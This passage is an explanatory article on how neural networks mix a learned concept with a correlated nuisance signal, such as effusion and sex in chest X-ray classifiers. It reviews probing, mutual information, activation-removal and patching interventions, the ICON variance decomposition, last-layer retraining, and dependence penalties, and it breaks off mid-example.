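# Separating learned concepts from correlated nuisance signals in neural networks

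## What does it mean for a concept to be mixed with a nuisance signal?

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. The vector of activations for one input at a given layer is the network's representation of that input. Researchers read these vectors to find out what a network has learned, and sometimes edit them to change its behaviour. Both are harder when two properties nearly always occur together in the training data, because the network tends to store them together. A pattern of activations that seems to represent one property may instead represent the other, or a blend of the two.

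For example, a chest X-ray that shows a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, also shows a good deal about the patient's sex. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses a training set drawn from CheXpert, a public archive, in which the two labels match in 95% of images, so the men mostly have an effusion and the women mostly do not. Half the images show the disease and half the patients are men. The pairing is deliberately extreme. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) reports a much milder link of the same kind, between effusion and age, in another public archive, where patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than those without.

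In this example, effusion is the *concept*, a property of the input that a person can name and label, and that we want to find in the representation. Sex is a *nuisance signal*, meaning something else the representation encodes that should not bear on the concept or the task. It is a *correlated nuisance* because it co-occurs with the concept in the data, and it is a *shortcut* if the model relies on it. These labels depend on the task. For a program that estimates sex from a skeleton, sex would be the concept. Brown and colleagues also point out that sex can be proper evidence for a diagnosis, since breast cancer is more common in women, and that a classifier may do worse without it. People therefore have to decide what counts as a nuisance, because they can't determine it by measuring the network.

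The harm appears when the pairing changes. Müller and Berens measured an ordinary classifier's AUROC, the percent chance that it scores a random image with an effusion above a random image without one, so guessing gives 50. The classifier reached 79 on test images in which sex and effusion were uncorrelated and 46 on images with the pairing inverted. It also reached 79 on the archive's own test images, so testing on those alone would not have exposed the problem. The changed pairings are examples of a *correlation shift*, a difference between training and test data in how strongly two properties co-occur. Such shifts can also occur without an experimenter arranging them. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) note in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that patient demographics are likely to differ between hospitals.

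### Presence, redundancy and use

Saying that sex and effusion are "mixed" in a classifier that diagnoses effusion can mean that its representation contains information about sex, that two features carry the same information, or that the model uses sex to make its diagnosis. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

To test whether a representation contains a concept, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the representation while the network stays frozen. Müller and Berens divided their representation into a part trained for effusion and a part trained for sex. A probe on the effusion part of the ordinary classifier predicted the patient's sex with 85% accuracy and the effusion with only 68%. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease classifiers in radiology, ophthalmology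 and dermatology also carry significant information about age, race and sex in their penultimate layers.

Being able to predict a nuisance signal from a network's features is weak evidence of anything beyond the signal's presence in those features. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, froze several networks, gave each a new final layer, and trained only that layer to predict sex or race. The AUROC for sex was above 0.90 with the disease classifiers, and also with a network previously trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Even a network with random, untrained weights gave an AUROC for race of 0.67 to 0.75, depending on the group, where 0.5 is chance. The X-rays contain this information, and many transformations of the images preserve it.

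A probe can recover information that a network does not use, as Glocker and colleagues show with a toy problem. Points on a plane differ in colour, which depends on, say, the sum of their two coordinates, and in shape, which depends on the difference. A network that learns to tell the colours apart needs both coordinates. A probe can then recover shape perfectly from those coordinates, although shape has no bearing on colour and the network does not use it to decide colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may also detect a correlate of its target, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Similarly, a probe trained to detect effusion on images in which the effusion and sex labels match 95% of the time could instead detect sex.

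Redundancy between two features depends on the dataset as well as the features. Suppose one feature encodes effusion without error and another encodes sex without error, so neither is contaminated. Each still predicts the other 95% of the time on the training images, but in the same network they share no information on images where sex and effusion are uncorrelated. Redundancy therefore does not by itself prove that a feature is mixed, and a measurement of it holds only for the data used.

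A model uses a signal if its output depends on that signal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, trained linear classifiers on representations from frozen general-purpose image networks to detect ten findings, such as fluid or an enlarged heart. Of the patient attributes they tested, sex was the easiest to read from the representations (AUROC 0.942). They then subtracted from each representation whatever a linear function of sex could predict and retrained the classifiers. AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the largest loss for any attribute. Kim and colleagues note that the result covers only linear use, since a small nonlinear network could still recover sex from the edited representations at 0.97. They also note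 that a loss after removal may reflect image features that accompany heart failure rather than heart failure itself.

Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the training data. They compared chest X-ray models whose representations held about the same amount of information about age: a probe could guess a patient's age to within roughly nine years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of patient age in models trained on age-balanced data, and by 47% in models trained on data with a strong link between age and effusion. A probe for age could not have distinguished these models, although a disparity in performance between age groups is not quite the same as a model using age.

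A poor probe score also doesn't prove that a model ignores a signal. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects, using both probes and patching, which copies activations from one input's computation into another's to see whether the output changes. In the middle layers, patching the vectors for the objects changed the model's count even though probes found little count information there. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well, but patching had no effect.

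### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory supplies a common unit for presence and redundancy. It starts from *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable $X$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The entropy of a yes-or-no variable that comes out "yes" with probability $p$ is usually written $H(p)$.

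*Mutual information* (MI) is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The sum measures how far the actual joint distribution of the two variables is from the one they would have if they were independent, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For activations, which vary continuously, integrals over densities replace the sums.

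*Conditional mutual information* (CMI) is what remains between two variables once a third is known:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x,y \mid z)\,\|\,p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)\big)\big] = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$$

Funke and colleagues give the example that countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person. National wealth accounts for much of this link, so chocolate consumption provides less information about laureates once we know how rich each country is. Conditioning can also create a dependence. When two fair coins are tossed, the result of one gives no information about the other, but if we know whether they match, either result determines the other. The mutual information (MI) between the coins is therefore zero, while their conditional mutual information (CMI), given whether they match, is one bit.

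The two balanced labels in the X-ray example give a number to keep in mind. Before anyone looks at the sex label, uncertainty about effusion is one bit. Afterwards the only open question is whether this is one of the 5% of images in which the labels disagree, and that leaves $H(0.05) = 0.29$ bits. The labels therefore share

$$I = 1 - H(0.05) = 0.71 \text{ bits} \approx 0.49 \text{ nats}$$

Shared information is far from linear in the rate of agreement. Labels that agree in 75% of cases, which most people would call a strong link, share only 0.19 bits.

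*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) states the three properties of mutual information (MI) that methods built on it rely on most. One is that MI is zero if and only if the two variables are independent. A correlation coefficient, by contrast, can be zero even when one variable fully determines the other along a curve.

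Processing also cannot increase MI, a result called the *data processing inequality*: for any function $g$, $I(X;g(Y)) \le I(X;Y)$. A representation cannot hold more information about sex than the image did, and the diagnosis cannot hold more than the representation. If the final representation carried no information about sex, the output computed from it could carry none either, so presence is necessary for use. A probe's guess is also computed from the representation, so the information in the guess is a lower bound on the information in the representation. When the two sexes are equally common, a probe that is right 85% of the time on fresh data shows that the representation holds at least $1 - H(0.15) = 0.39$ bits about sex. A better probe might find more.

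Finally, MI does not change when we apply an invertible map (one that a second map can undo exactly) to either variable. Rotating, stretching or reversibly scrambling the activations therefore leaves their MI with sex unchanged, though a linear probe may succeed before the scrambling and fail after it. MI measures all the information the activations carry about sex, however the network stores it, while a probe measures only the information that its type of probe can extract. For example, the edited representations of Kim and colleagues still contained information about sex after its linear trace was gone.

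### Why training mixes the signals

An ordinary classifier learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on the training labels. A rule that used only sex would label 95% of the X-ray images correctly, so the classifier can learn to distinguish effusion from sex only from the remaining 5%. Sex may also be easier to learn. In Müller and Berens's classifier, a probe scored 89% for sex and 68% for effusion, each predicted from its own part of the representation. Glocker and colleagues describe the worry that a model will use a patient characteristic as a shortcut when it is easier to extract than the disease.

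More images of the same kind would help with the rare cases but would not remove the second cause, noise. For example, the appearance of the lungs in a blurred X-ray of a man might favour "no effusion" by four to one. In the training data 95% of men have an effusion, so the odds from sex alone are nineteen to one in favour. If the appearance of the lungs depends on the disease and not on sex, Bayes' rule gives combined odds of 19 to 4 for an effusion, a probability of 83%. That is the correct answer for the training population. A classifier that ignored sex would make more errors there, so training pushes the weights towards using it. In a test set from a hospital where half the men and half the women have an effusion, the correct probability for the same X-ray is 20%.

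The classifier relies less on sex when the image is clearer. If the evidence from the lungs had favoured "no effusion" by a thousand to one, the man's sex would have raised the probability of disease only to about 2%. Funke and colleagues derive the same effect exactly for a linear regression, where the best predictor uses the correlation to compensate for information lost to noise, even though the labels for both properties are correct.

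## How can one tell a feature the model uses from one that only correlates with it?

A probe alone can't show whether a chest X-ray classifier relies on the patient's sex or merely encodes it. Researchers therefore either change the activations and observe the output, or analyse the activations statistically while accounting for the correlation between sex and effusion. Many of these interventions use a probe to decide what to change, so it helps to know first what a probe's score means.

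### What a probe's score means

A probe's accuracy depends on the network, the network's training data, and the probe's design and labelled data, as Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). An accuracy of 87.8% therefore means little without a baseline. Common baselines are the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent label and the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network.

A high score may also reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network learned. If a representation distinguishes its inputs from one another, a flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because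 these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed at this *control task* only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly with the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% with the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was hardly better at parts of speech but far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

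The control can also change which layer seems to represent part of speech better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between their accuracy on real tags and on random tags was larger on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word can often predict the tag without using any grammatical information.

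*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. If a word always gets the same random label, that label is available wherever the word can be identified. The paper's own method, which prompts the language model for the answer, scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe, although another experiment in the paper had indicated the opposite. The difference between scores on real and random tags therefore depends both on how much the probe can memorise and on how easily it can identify the word. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build such controls for properties of whole sentences.

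*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes a large difference in probe accuracy as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself, but a close correlate of the property can also produce one. For example, a probe for effusion that uses only the patient's sex would score 95% on images like the training images and about 50% on new images with random labels.

A stricter control trains probes on labels that keep only their correlation with the nuisance signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when patched into another computation. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position and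 trains a second set of probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 original probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For the X-rays, the equivalent would be to shuffle the effusion labels among the men and, separately, among the women. A probe that reads only sex would score 95% with either set of labels. A perfect probe for effusion would score 100% with the real labels, but no probe could beat 95% on new images with the shuffled ones. The two scores can differ by at most five points because sex predicts the wrong effusion label in only 5% of the images.

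Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the networks' representations.

### A network that ignores what it encodes

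Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives three digits, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = i+j, \qquad h_2 = i+j+k, \qquad h_3 = k$$

$$\text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 1\cdot h_2 + 0\cdot h_3$$

The output weights of $h_1$ and $h_3$ are zero, so we could set $h_1$ to 100 without changing any answer. Yet a probe on $h_1$ recovers $i+j$ without error, and a probe on $h_3$ recovers $k$. Someone who saw only these probe scores might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third to the result.

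We can read the weights in this network, but in a large network the activations pass through many further layers that combine them nonlinearly. Inspecting the weights then rarely shows whether a signal reaches the output. Changing the activations tests this more directly.

### Removing a property

One kind of intervention removes a property from the representation and measures the effect on the network's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Their procedure has four steps:

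1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the representation.
2. Project the representation so that it no longer varies along the directions the probe used.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat, until a probe does no better than guessing the most frequent label, to within one percentage point.
4. Pass the altered representation to the rest of the network, leave that part unchanged, and see how many words it now predicts correctly.

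Removing anything from a representation may damage the network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. If the random removal does as much harm as the targeted one, the experiment gives no evidence that the network uses the property. The table shows the results for words that were present in BERT's input. BERT's accuracy on these words was about 94% before any removal.

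| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal (%) | Word accuracy after targeted removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
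| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Part of speech clearly matters, since removing the 12-tag version caused a 32-point drop, compared with about 4 points for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy for a probe to read, but removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the last one. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to the damage from removal, though a sample of six could reveal only a very strong relation.

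The random control matters most for grammatical relations. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and even random removal reduced accuracy to 12.3%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as in its training, targeted and random removal both reduced accuracy to 4.67%. The procedure nominally removed 820 directions, more than the vectors contain, so this result cannot show whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

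Removing a property from a representation may also remove features correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the property's true label alongside the altered representation and retrained the final word-prediction step. Accuracy returned to above 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached 73.8%. They conclude that the missing label accounts for most of the damage to the other properties, but that removing grammatical relations must have removed other features too.

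This check is weak when the correlation is strong. Suppose removing information about sex from an X-ray classifier also removes most of the information about effusion. If we then supply the patient's sex and retrain the output layer on the original images, the classifier can recover to 95% accuracy using sex alone, even though most of the information about effusion is gone. The check should use images in which sex and effusion are uncorrelated.

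Retraining the classifier after the removal also changes what the test measures. Kim and colleagues retrained theirs after subtracting the linear trace of sex, to test whether a classifier needs that trace to diagnose disease. Amnesic probing leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so it tests whether that particular network relies on the removed signal. A network may rely heavily on a signal that it could do without after retraining.

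### Swapping activations between inputs

Geiger and colleagues use patching, which they call an *interchange intervention*, to test a specific hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. Take the hypothesis that the adding network first computes $i+j$, stores the result in $h_1$, and then adds $k$. The test runs as follows:

1. Run the network on $(1,2,3)$. The output is 6.
2. Run it on $(4,5,6)$ and record $h_1$, which is 9.
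3. Run it on $(1,2,3)$ again, but set $h_1$ to 9.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. If the network really adds $k$ to the value in $h_1$, the output should be $9+3=12$.

The output is still 6, so the hypothesis is false, even though a probe on $h_1$ would be perfect. A network with the same hidden units but output weights of 1, 0 and 1 would pass the same test. It would give the same answers as the original on every ordinary input, so we could distinguish the two only by intervening or inspecting the weights.

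Comparing the output with a prediction is more informative than only checking whether the output changes. Swapping $h_2$ changes the output to 15, so $h_2$ matters, but it doesn't behave as a store for $i+j$. Fully confirming a hypothesis would require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, but in practice researchers test a sample of pairs. They also have to search the network for where the hypothesised quantity might be.

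Geiger and colleagues then applied the method to networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known procedure works out the answer phrase by phrase. A classifier based on BERT answered 88.5% of test questions correctly, and swapping its activations showed that its internal computation partly followed that procedure. An older type of network answered 46.3% correctly, and its activations did not follow the procedure.

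When two properties are correlated, the inputs for an activation swap must be chosen carefully. Swapping activations between a man with an effusion and a woman without one may change both the sex and the disease that the representation encodes, so if the diagnosis changes, we can't tell which was responsible. To isolate sex, we need a man and a woman who both have an effusion or both lack one. Such pairs are available, but each includes one of the unusual patients who make up only 5% of the data.

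### Completeness and selectivity

If an intervention leaves part of a property in place, a network that uses the property may seem not to. If it also disturbs other properties, a network may seem to use the targeted property when it doesn't. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure these failures separately in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* *Completeness* is how thoroughly an intervention changes the property it targets, and *selectivity* is how little it changes other properties. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity.

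Both measurements use a second set of probes, trained on separate data, to read the altered activations. If an intervention aims to change a singular subject to plural, completeness is the probability that the second probe now gives to "plural". If the aim is to remove grammatical number altogether, the probe should give each value a probability of one half. For a property with $k$ values, completeness is then

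$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. A probe that still gives 90% to "singular" is at a distance of 0.4, so completeness is 0.2. Selectivity is 1 when the probe's probabilities for a property that should not change stay the same, and it falls as they move. An overall score, *reliability*, is the harmonic mean of the two. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and little completeness, so its reliability is poor.

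The test used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose "locks" over "lock". The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of the noun just before the verb, "keys". Canby and colleagues balanced the data for the second set of probes so that the two nouns' numbers were independent, since a probe trained on correlated data might detect the wrong noun's number. They left the natural correlation in the data used for the interventions, as most users would.

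In BERT's last layer, the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same kind of linear probe but pushes activations to the side that the probe labels with the opposite grammatical number. It scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83 on the same measures. Methods that use a nonlinear probe to change the number had a reliability of 0.51 to 0.55 in that layer, mainly because they disturbed the other noun's number. But they were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12, and no method did well in every layer.

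More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. But even the best method in its layer had a selectivity of 0.72, which leaves room for error when a concept has a close correlate. The evidence also comes from one fairly small language model, one task and two yes-or-no properties.

The second set of probes was trained on ordinary activations, where each noun is either singular or plural, so their predictions may be arbitrary when an intervention has removed information about grammatical number. Canby and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the low completeness of removal methods, so the score of 0.33 may partly reflect a measurement problem.

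### Activations that no input produces

Removing a feature can produce activations unlike any the network had in training, so a drop in accuracy may show only that the activations were strange. English has no noun without grammatical number, for example, and few X-rays show a body with no trace of sex. Changing the feature's value, as from "boy" to "boys", at least has a counterpart in real text. Swapping all of a layer's activations for those from another input is safer still, since a real input produced the whole set, but swapping one unit or direction can create a combination that no input would produce.

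Such a combination can also switch on a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem. To illustrate it, suppose the adding network has a fourth hidden unit, $h_4$, that is zero for every input and has an output weight of 2. This unit has no effect on any ordinary answer.

Now suppose a researcher tests a direction that points equally along $h_1$ and $h_4$. A probe could use this direction to read $i+j$ perfectly, because a unit that is always zero cannot spoil its predictions. For the inputs $(1,2,3)$ and $(4,5,6)$, $h_1$ is 3 and 9. Swapping the component along the shared direction spreads the difference of 6 equally over the two units, so $h_1$ rises from 3 to 6 and $h_4$ from 0 to 3. The output becomes

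$$h_2 + 2h_4 = 6 + 2\cdot 3 = 12$$

This is exactly what the false hypothesis predicted for every pair of inputs. The direction combined $h_1$, which carries information that the network does not use, with $h_4$, which can affect the output but never does in normal use. Removing the direction would also seem to confirm the hypothesis, since the output would fall to $k$. Swapping either $h_1$ or $h_4$ alone exposes the mistake, because the output does not change. It is much harder to know which parts of a direction to test separately in a network with thousands of units per layer.

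### Dividing up the variance

A statistical analysis avoids creating strange activations because it doesn't alter the network. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that probes mislead mainly because they test one concept at a time. Their method, ICON (short for "independent canonical concepts"), analyses all the labelled concepts together, along with the outcome the network should predict, and estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations is attributable to each.

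The method needs a set of held-out inputs with labels. Let $H$ be the table of activations, with one row per input, and $C$ the table of concept and outcome labels, both rescaled so that every column has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A standard technique called partial least squares finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as strongly as possible:

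$$\max_{\|u\|=\|v\|=1} \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\,Cv)$$

This yields a component of the activations, $\tilde h_1 = Hu$, and a matching combination of labels. ICON subtracts from each table the part that its own component accounts for, then searches the remainder for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% to the total squared covariance. The activation components are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances can be added without double counting.

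The next step finds how much of each component the labels can predict by linear regression, a fraction written $R_i^2$. The share of the layer's variance explained through component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i = \frac{\|\gamma_i\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde h_i)\,R_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

where $\gamma_i$ records how strongly each activation depends on the component. Whatever remains is the *unexplained share*. The shares and the unexplained part sum to one in every layer, so users can compare layers, which they cannot do with probe accuracies.

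Finally, ICON divides each component's share among the original labels. It adds the labels to a regression one at a time, in order of their squared weights in the blend. Each label gets credit only for variance that the earlier labels left unexplained. Suppose a component encodes only sex. In the X-ray data, the labels for sex and effusion have a correlation of 0.9, so effusion alone would explain 81% of the component's variance. But ICON enters sex first, which leaves no variance for effusion to explain, so effusion gets no credit.

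#### Tests of the method

Rane and colleagues first used artificial images in which they controlled every cause. Of 100 labelled concepts, only 15 affected the images, and many of the others only correlated with those 15. To get the true answer, they varied each concept in the process that generated the images and measured how much of each layer's variance this caused. They again measured error as the total variation distance, where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means complete disagreement.

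Two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34, compared with 0.52 for the best of seven alternatives. One layer before the output, the errors were 0.22 and 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's importance grew eight- to twelve-fold under a linear probe but by at most a fifth under ICON. ICON's error levelled off with about 250 labelled images, which is useful in medicine, where labels are scarce.

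These figures favour ICON somewhat, because the true answer is a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates. Probe scores measure something else, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of the probes' error reflects this difference in scale. In the hidden layers, the true answer also reflects whether a concept is present more than whether the model uses it. Thirteen concepts that appeared in the images but had no bearing on the outcome accounted for 72–84% of the true importance two layers before the output and only 1–2% at the output.

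The second experiment used photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues pasted an image artifact, the dark frame of a microscope lens, into a chosen proportion of the melanoma pictures. They then examined a classifier trained without the artifact, using test sets in which the correlation between artifact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers at every correlation. A linear probe gave it more importance as the correlation increased, up to 12%, although the classifier was the same each time.

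ICON also responded when a classifier did use the shortcut. As the share of melanoma training pictures with the artifact rose from 0% to 90% across classifiers, the artifact's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, and the accuracy that depended on it rose to 7.0 percentage points. The artifact remained prominent up to the output in the classifier trained with it in 40% of melanoma pictures, but faded after the early layers in the clean classifier. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through the layers rather than relying on its score in any one of them.

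These percentages are shares of the variance that the labels explain. The labels left about 80% or more of the total variance unexplained in the hidden layers. At the output, they left about 55% unexplained for the clean classifier and 42% for the one trained with 40%. Rane and colleagues also assume that an artifact absent from training has no true importance in the last two layers. That is reasonable, but an unfamiliar object can still disturb a network's output. Comparing the diagnoses for a picture with and without the frame would test the assumption directly.

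They then examined networks trained on brain scans, where nobody knew the right answer. One network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, and according to ICON, sex was the main influence on its output. After they retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance, which supports ICON's result.

Another network estimated people's ages to within 2.9 years on average. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to true age and under 1% to the other concepts combined, with 22% unexplained. After age, the probe ranked employment status highest, which is closely tied to age through retirement. A separate statistical test checked whether the estimates depended on each of eight other concepts once age and the remaining seven were known. It found a dependence for the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after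 age, which did not include employment status.

#### What ICON can miss

Giving shared variance to the strongest label reduces false alarms, but it can hide a shortcut. Suppose an X-ray classifier's output is 0.55 times the effusion label plus 0.45 times the sex label, each coded as +1 or −1, so it relies on sex nearly as much as on the disease. With a correlation of 0.9 between the labels, effusion has a slightly larger weight, enters the regression first and takes

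$$\frac{(0.55 + 0.9\cdot 0.45)^2}{0.55^2 + 0.45^2 + 2\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.55\cdot 0.45} = 0.96$$

of the variance. Sex is left with 4%. If we exchanged the two coefficients, sex would receive 96% and effusion 4%, although the classifier would have changed very little. On images where sex and effusion are uncorrelated, the original classifier would show 60% for effusion and 40% for sex. Rane and colleagues describe the rule as a convention, since no analysis of correlated labels alone can determine who owns the shared variance. For an auditor looking for shortcuts, a small share for sex in strongly correlated data is not reassuring.

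ICON also detects only linear relationships. Its unexplained share includes both concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly and unlabelled concepts, and the method cannot separate the two. In the skin-lesion classifiers, most of what the hidden layers contained could have been either kind.

A concept can explain variance in a layer without affecting the network's output. In the adding network, $h_1$ and $h_3$ vary a great deal, and ICON would count that variance in the hidden layer although the output ignores both. ICON also rescales every activation to the same spread, so it does not account for how strongly later layers respond to each one. This problem mostly disappears at the output, but an association with the output can still come from an unlabelled property that accompanies the concept. Rane and colleagues say that ICON's findings need to be confirmed by targeted tests, and that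 when its results can be interpreted causally is still an open question.

### Features that a network encodes but neglects

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right feature. If we decided that $k$ was a nuisance in the adding network and wanted only $i+j$, we could change the output weights to 1, 0 and 0 and leave the hidden units as they are. The output would then use $h_1$, which the original network ignores.

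In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found something similar in image classifiers. One test used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. An ordinary classifier does badly on the unusual combinations. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 75% to about 93%. The frozen layers already encoded the bird well enough, but the original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

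The retrained layer is in effect a linear probe, trained on data without the correlation and then used as the network's output layer. The experiment therefore shows which features the earlier layers make available, including some that the original classifier underused. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* and found that ordinary training often produced features about as good as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. Architecture and pretraining had a large effect.

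In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on data that included medical images. They found that retraining could improve accuracy on the worst group while the classifier remained susceptible to the spurious feature. Higher accuracy on unusual cases therefore does not prove that a network has stopped using a shortcut, and the retrained network needs the same interventional tests as the original.

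Retraining the last layer also cannot restore information that earlier layers have discarded, by the data processing inequality. If the effusion score in Müller and Berens's ordinary classifier is low because the features contain little information about effusion, rather than because the probe is weak, a new output layer would do little better. Improving the score would require changing the earlier layers.

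## How does a penalty make two parts of a representation carry different information?

To change what the earlier layers encode, researchers add a term to the training loss that grows when two parts of the representation depend on each other. The usual design is a *split representation*. An encoder, meaning all the layers up to the representation, turns an X-ray into two vectors, $z_1$ and $z_2$. One linear classifier predicts effusion from $z_1$, and another predicts sex from $z_2$. Müller and Berens train the whole network on the loss

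$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,(\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2) + \lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the errors of the two classifiers and $D$ measures the dependence between the parts. The errors are cross-entropies, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for less dependence.

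The aim is to keep sex out of the diagnosis, but a second classifier still teaches the network to recognise sex so that the penalty can compare $z_1$ with a $z_2$ that encodes it. A trace of sex in $z_1$ then normally makes the two parts dependent, which raises $D$. Without the second classifier, the encoder could bring $D$ to zero by giving every image the same $z_2$, since a constant shares no information with $z_1$.

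Researchers without labels for the nuisance need another way to rule out such empty solutions. In *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, Mai and Han (2026) split features of speech, sound and video into an "invariant" and a "spurious" part, and train a decoder to rebuild the original features from both. This prevents the encoder from discarding information, but the encoder could still put everything in one part and nothing in the other. Their method relies on a further term that trains the invariant part to predict the label equally well in different environments.

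### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

The simplest choice for $D$ is the covariance between the parts. For a batch of images, we compute the covariance of every entry of $z_1$ with every entry of $z_2$ and sum the squares. This takes little compute and needs no extra network, but it detects only linear relationships.

Suppose a feature $z$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a second feature is its square. Then

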